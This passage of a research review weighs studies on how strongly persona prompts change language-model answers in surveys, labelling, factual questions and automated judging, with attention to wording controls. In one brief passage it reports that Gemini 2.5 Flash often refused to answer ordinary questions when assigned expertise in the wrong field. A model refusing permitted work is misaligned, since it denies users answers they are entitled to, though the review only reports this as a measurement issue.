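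Much of that 92.3% follows from the choice of personas. We estimate from the published means and standard deviations that the share would have been about 98% with only the low and high personas, and about 17% if the study had compared only the moderate persona with no persona. The prompts also described the symptoms that the questionnaire covered, so the task came close to asking the models to repeat their instructions.

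*Stable Personas* separated the effect of persona from that of wording by using three prompt formats that were meant to be equivalent. The moderate persona scored 21.1 when the prompt described symptoms in words, 19.3 when a paraphrase described them in a different order, and 15.1 when the prompt gave numerical ratings. This 6-point spread is larger than the 3.8-point gap between the moderate persona and no persona. However, a rating of 4 out of 7 may not mean the same as "sometimes", so the 1.8-point difference between the two verbal versions is a better estimate of the effect of rewording.

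This spread doesn't show in the 0.5% figure for two reasons. First, the extreme personas make the total variance so large that a difference of a few points accounts for little of it. Second, the numerical format lowered the moderate persona's scores but raised the high persona's, and the statistical model had no term for an interaction between format and persona. The gap between the low and high personas is far too large for wording to explain, but a comparison of two similar personas could easily depend on the format.

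For a second measure, which relied less on repetition, three models rated the symptoms in each persona's account of a working day without seeing the persona's instructions. The persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance in those ratings too. In longer conversations, however, ratings of the high persona fell from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 after eighteen, while its own questionnaire score stayed at about 28. A questionnaire can therefore overstate how strongly a persona still shows in a model's behaviour.

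### Labelling subjective texts

If a model imitated people faithfully, its persona effects would be about as large as the differences between those people. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) estimated those differences from ten sets of texts that people had labelled for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Their regression predicted each label from the labeller's attributes, such as age and gender, and sometimes attitudes, with a separate intercept for each text.

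The attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in people's labels, while differences between the texts explained 20% to 73%. By contrast, attributes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. These percentages describe people, so they don't measure how much personas influence models. They do imply that a model whose toxicity labels vary widely with the persona probably overstates how much these attributes affect people's labels.

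Hu and Collier then gave six models the labellers' attributes and checked whether predictions improved. On one toxicity dataset, adding the persona lowered the share of variance in human labels explained by GPT-4's answers from 56% to 53%. It raised Llama 2 70B's share from 17% to 40%, still below GPT-4's share without a persona. They describe the Llama 2 models as arguably too sensitive to personas. They reordered and paraphrased the attributes on only one dataset, so their results on the other datasets do not separate the effect of the persona from the effect of its wording.

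In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues examined which attributes help a model simulate survey respondents. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each of 20 questions per survey, they built personas from five of the respondents' other answers.

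Choosing the five answers that correlated most strongly with the target question worked better than asking the model which five mattered. Even the most consistent model, Llama 3.3 70B, chose its most frequent pick in only 58% of its runs. The correlation method needs human answers to the target question or a similar one, but researchers most want a simulation when those answers are scarce.

Personas worked best on questions that divided people, and prompts without a persona worked best where people agreed. Part of this pattern follows from the measure, which compares the overall distribution of answers. A model that keeps giving one default answer will match a population that nearly always gives that answer, but not a divided one. Shuffling the simulated answers among respondents would not change the score, so the measure doesn't test whether each persona gave the right answer. Fröhling and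 colleagues did not vary the wording of the personas.

### Answering factual questions

Expert roles have mostly failed to help models answer questions that have right answers. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that none of four model families answered factual questions better overall with a role than without one. They called the effect of each role "largely random". In a large test of 2024-era models, Luz de Araujo and Roth likewise found no reliable gain from expert personas over no persona.

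*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with harder questions and newer models. Six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the average differences.

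On the science questions, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. On the other question set, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, by as much as 8.9 points for an engineering expert (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). Personas with little knowledge did more harm, and o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler. But the persona of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up" raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by 9.8 points (p = 0.005), which may be due to chance given the dozens of comparisons.

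Three features of the study make its results harder to interpret. The standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the baseline included a flattering description. When assigned expertise in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.6 of its 25 attempts per question, and such refusals can lower a score without any loss of knowledge. Each persona had only one description, so the large swings on individual questions could have come from the role or from its wording.

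Expert roles have more influence on open-ended answers. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that detailed expert personas raised the quality scores of written answers in five of eight categories. Every version of the expert persona lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, and the shortest version lowered it least. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found small average differences in quality, with the best results for advice on medicine and psychology. Its model judges may have favoured professional terminology, which an expert role encourages.

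One way to rule out wording as the cause of a persona effect is to create the persona without words. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the activity of neurons they had linked to five personality traits. They set each trait high or low in eight small open-weight models at temperature 0. Averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised instruction-following scores by 10.9 to 15.1 points and lowered multi-step reasoning scores by up to 39.5 points.

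These shifts are large, but personality probably did not cause most of them. If extraversion had caused the change, high and low extraversion should have moved accuracy in different directions, or at least by very different amounts. A side effect of altering the neurons is a likelier cause, and altering random neurons equally strongly would have helped test this. The gap between high and low settings is better evidence about personality. Its absolute size averaged 12 points for openness and 4 for neuroticism. In the Qwen2.5 family, effects on reasoning were largest in the 7-billion-parameter model and close to noise in the 14-billion-parameter one.

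### Judging other models' answers

The smallest figure comes from *SLMJury*, in which small models decided whether a student model's answer was correct. The judges saw a reference solution and gave 64,824 verdicts under each of six personas. The table shows the judges' accuracy when they answered in one word.

| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Range over six personas (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
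| Qwen3-14B | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 | 89.55% | 89.80% | 89.33% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% | 1.39 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% | 10.49 |

For Qwen3-14B, the gap between the strict and lenient personas is about 13 verdicts out of 64,824, though hundreds of verdicts could have changed in each direction and cancelled out.

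The range also doesn't show any effect that all six personas share. Every persona, including the opposites strict and lenient, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points and lowered Phi-4-mini's by 0.5 to 1.5 points. This suggests that the judges responded partly to having an extra system prompt. A neutral persona of similar length would have tested that, but *SLMJury* did not include one.

LLaMA-3.1-8B's loss of 10.2 points may not be a persona effect either. The lenient prompt told the judge to award partial credit and forgive errors, which changes the marking rule. A judge that follows this instruction will accept some wrong answers whatever its persona. A researcher could test the two separately by giving one judge the rule without a character and another an easy-going character without the rule. *SLMJury* used only one phrasing per persona, so it cannot distinguish the effect of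 the character from that of the wording or the instruction.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) isolated the effect of the role more carefully in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked models whether each text fitted a category, such as negative campaigning. The prompt had six optional parts, one of which was a role. Seven open-weight models labelled the texts under all 64 combinations, so the average effect of the role does not depend on which other parts were present.

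Including the role raised agreement with human coders by about 1.3 percentage points. Explicit classification rules raised it by 3.1 points, standardized label wording by 1.6, and a definition of the topic by 0.6. On these tasks, a researcher with limited time would do better to improve the rules than the role. But agreement is a net measure, like accuracy, and the design compared prompts with and without a role, not different wordings of the same role.

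### Predicting what one person would say

Personas can offer the most information when the task is to simulate a specific individual, but this task has some of the weakest results. *Item-Mean Surrogates* examined released predictions from four datasets. In the main one, GPT-4.1 had used detailed records of 1,728 people's earlier survey answers to predict their answers to 133 questions.

A model can look accurate on such a task just by knowing how people usually answer each question. To remove that advantage, the study subtracted the average human answer from both the real answer and the prediction. If *z* is person *p*'s answer to item *i*, *ẑ* the prediction and *z̄*ᵢ the average human answer, the score is

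$$R^2 = \mathrm{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi}-\bar z_i,\ \hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i\right)$$

GPT-4.1 scored 4.44%, compared with 2.19% when the persona contained only demographics and 0.10% when it was empty. When the researchers gave each person's prediction to somebody else in the same study, the score never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 attempts. The effect is therefore real and depends on who the persona is, but small. Predicting the average answer for everyone was slightly more accurate than using the model (76.9 against 75.8 on a 100-point scale).

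People's own inconsistency explains little of the shortfall. In a second dataset, the same participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Stable differences between people made up 61.2% of the variance around the question averages, the most that any prediction could explain. The model explained 5.28%, about 9% of that maximum. With other prompts, output formats and models, the variance explained ranged only from 3.87% to 6.21%.

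Despite GPT-4.1's score of 4.44%, the personas changed its answers considerably, though mostly not towards those of the people they described. For a typical question, the standard deviation of its predictions was 63% of that of the human answers. The model was running at temperature 0, so most of that variation must have come from differences between the prompts, chiefly the personas.

Suchecki and Florès also found that personas accounted for about three times as much variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers as in the humans' answers, yet the model's answers had a correlation of just 0.28 with those of the matched individuals. This persona effect would look small if measured only by accuracy, but large if measured only by how far the answers moved.

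### Wording controls and current models

The studies differ as much in their controls and models as in their results. The table lists the newest or largest models in each.

| Task | Study | Models | Did the study vary the persona's wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | *Stable Personas* | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, in three formats |
| Subjective labels | Hu and Collier | GPT-4 | On one dataset |
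| Survey distributions | Fröhling and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | No |
| Factual questions | Basil and colleagues | o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No |
| Judging answers | *SLMJury* | Phi-4, Qwen3-14B | No |
| Classifying political texts | Nakamura and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | No, only whether a role was present |
| One person's answers | *Item-Mean Surrogates* | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | Partly, by comparing prompts and formats |

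Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 label the texts, but only with the full prompt, so the effect of a role on those models is unknown. None of these studies tests a frontier model from 2026 with expert roles on factual questions or with personas given to automated judges. Small effects on older models are weak evidence about newer ones.

Studies of other tasks include newer models. Ji and colleagues found that roles made all eight of their models worse at following format instructions. They also scored the expert depth of the answers. A role raised the depth score by 7.7 points on a 100-point scale for GPT-5.4 and by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen3.5 models, but left Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost unchanged (−0.2). Model size does not explain the difference, since the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, gained as much as the smallest.

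*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) had the most recent models in this comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, play users and professionals. On all three, a persona's professional group was strongly associated with its priorities when reviewing a clinical screening tool. Users who put comfort first and users who wanted devices to run for less time also differed in how often a home assistant satisfied them. Persona effects on a task about a breakfast stop depended on the model. The contrasts were selected and parts of the set-up differed between models, so the results show that some persona effects recur on recent models but not how common such effects are.

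Checking that models agree is also no substitute for testing reworded prompts. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) compared simulated people with a published study of how trust and blood pressure together affected responses. One version of the personas matched the direction of five of the six published interactions, but adding one sentence about the theme reduced this to none. Researchers who had tested only the first version would have reported a success. Six directions are a coarse test, however, since guessing would match at least five about 11% of the time and none about 2% of the time.

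### Why might the effects differ so much?

The best-supported explanation is that a persona matters more when the question concerns something the persona describes. ADHD personas had a very large effect on a questionnaire about ADHD. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer. When they removed the three most influential attributes, the variation due to the persona fell by about half. When they removed only the top one, the second-ranked attribute became the most influential on 13 of 15 questions.

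*Item-Mean Surrogates* found a similar contrast. The model recovered a part of people's question-specific opinions that amounted to 13.4% of the variance on ten questions about support for policies, and 0.4% on 29 other questions. People differed from one another about as consistently on both sets. The results do not show whether the personas lacked information relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use it. A simple regression on the same records scored 9.0% in the main dataset, about twice GPT-4.1's result, so the records contained more usable information. However, the regression was fitted to other participants' answers to the same questions, which the model never saw.

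Relevance cannot fully explain persona effects, because Ren and colleagues' risk-seeking personas changed choices about wallpaper and phone cases, which had nothing to do with risk.

A second explanation is that personas change few verdicts when the model already strongly favours one answer. This would fit the stable judges in *SLMJury*, which could compare each answer with a reference solution. Nakamura and colleagues provide indirect support. In studies where human coders agreed relatively well, they compared the labels GPT-OSS-20B gave under two randomly chosen prompts. The labels differed 4% of the time on texts that the coders had labelled unanimously, and 17% of the time on texts that had divided them. Five of the other six models showed the same pattern, but Mistral 7B did not.

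Those prompts differed in rules and label wording as well as in role, so the result concerns prompts in general. Noise between repeated runs may also contribute. When the researchers ran one prompt ten times at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 11% of the unanimous texts and 41% of the divisive ones. None of the studies in the table measured how strongly a model favoured its answer without a persona and then checked whether personas changed mainly the weakly favoured answers, so this explanation is plausible for personas but untested here.

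The refund analyst could test both explanations on the same complaints by estimating the probability of "refund" for each one under the plain prompt, then under several lawyer descriptions and their neutral partners. If only the strength of the default matters, the lawyer persona should shift the log-odds by similar amounts on every complaint, and verdicts should change mainly where the probability was already close to one half. If relevance matters, the shift in log-odds should be larger on complaints that depend on a legal right, such as those about a faulty product, than on those about a rude email. The analyst should classify the complaints as legal or not before seeing any verdicts.
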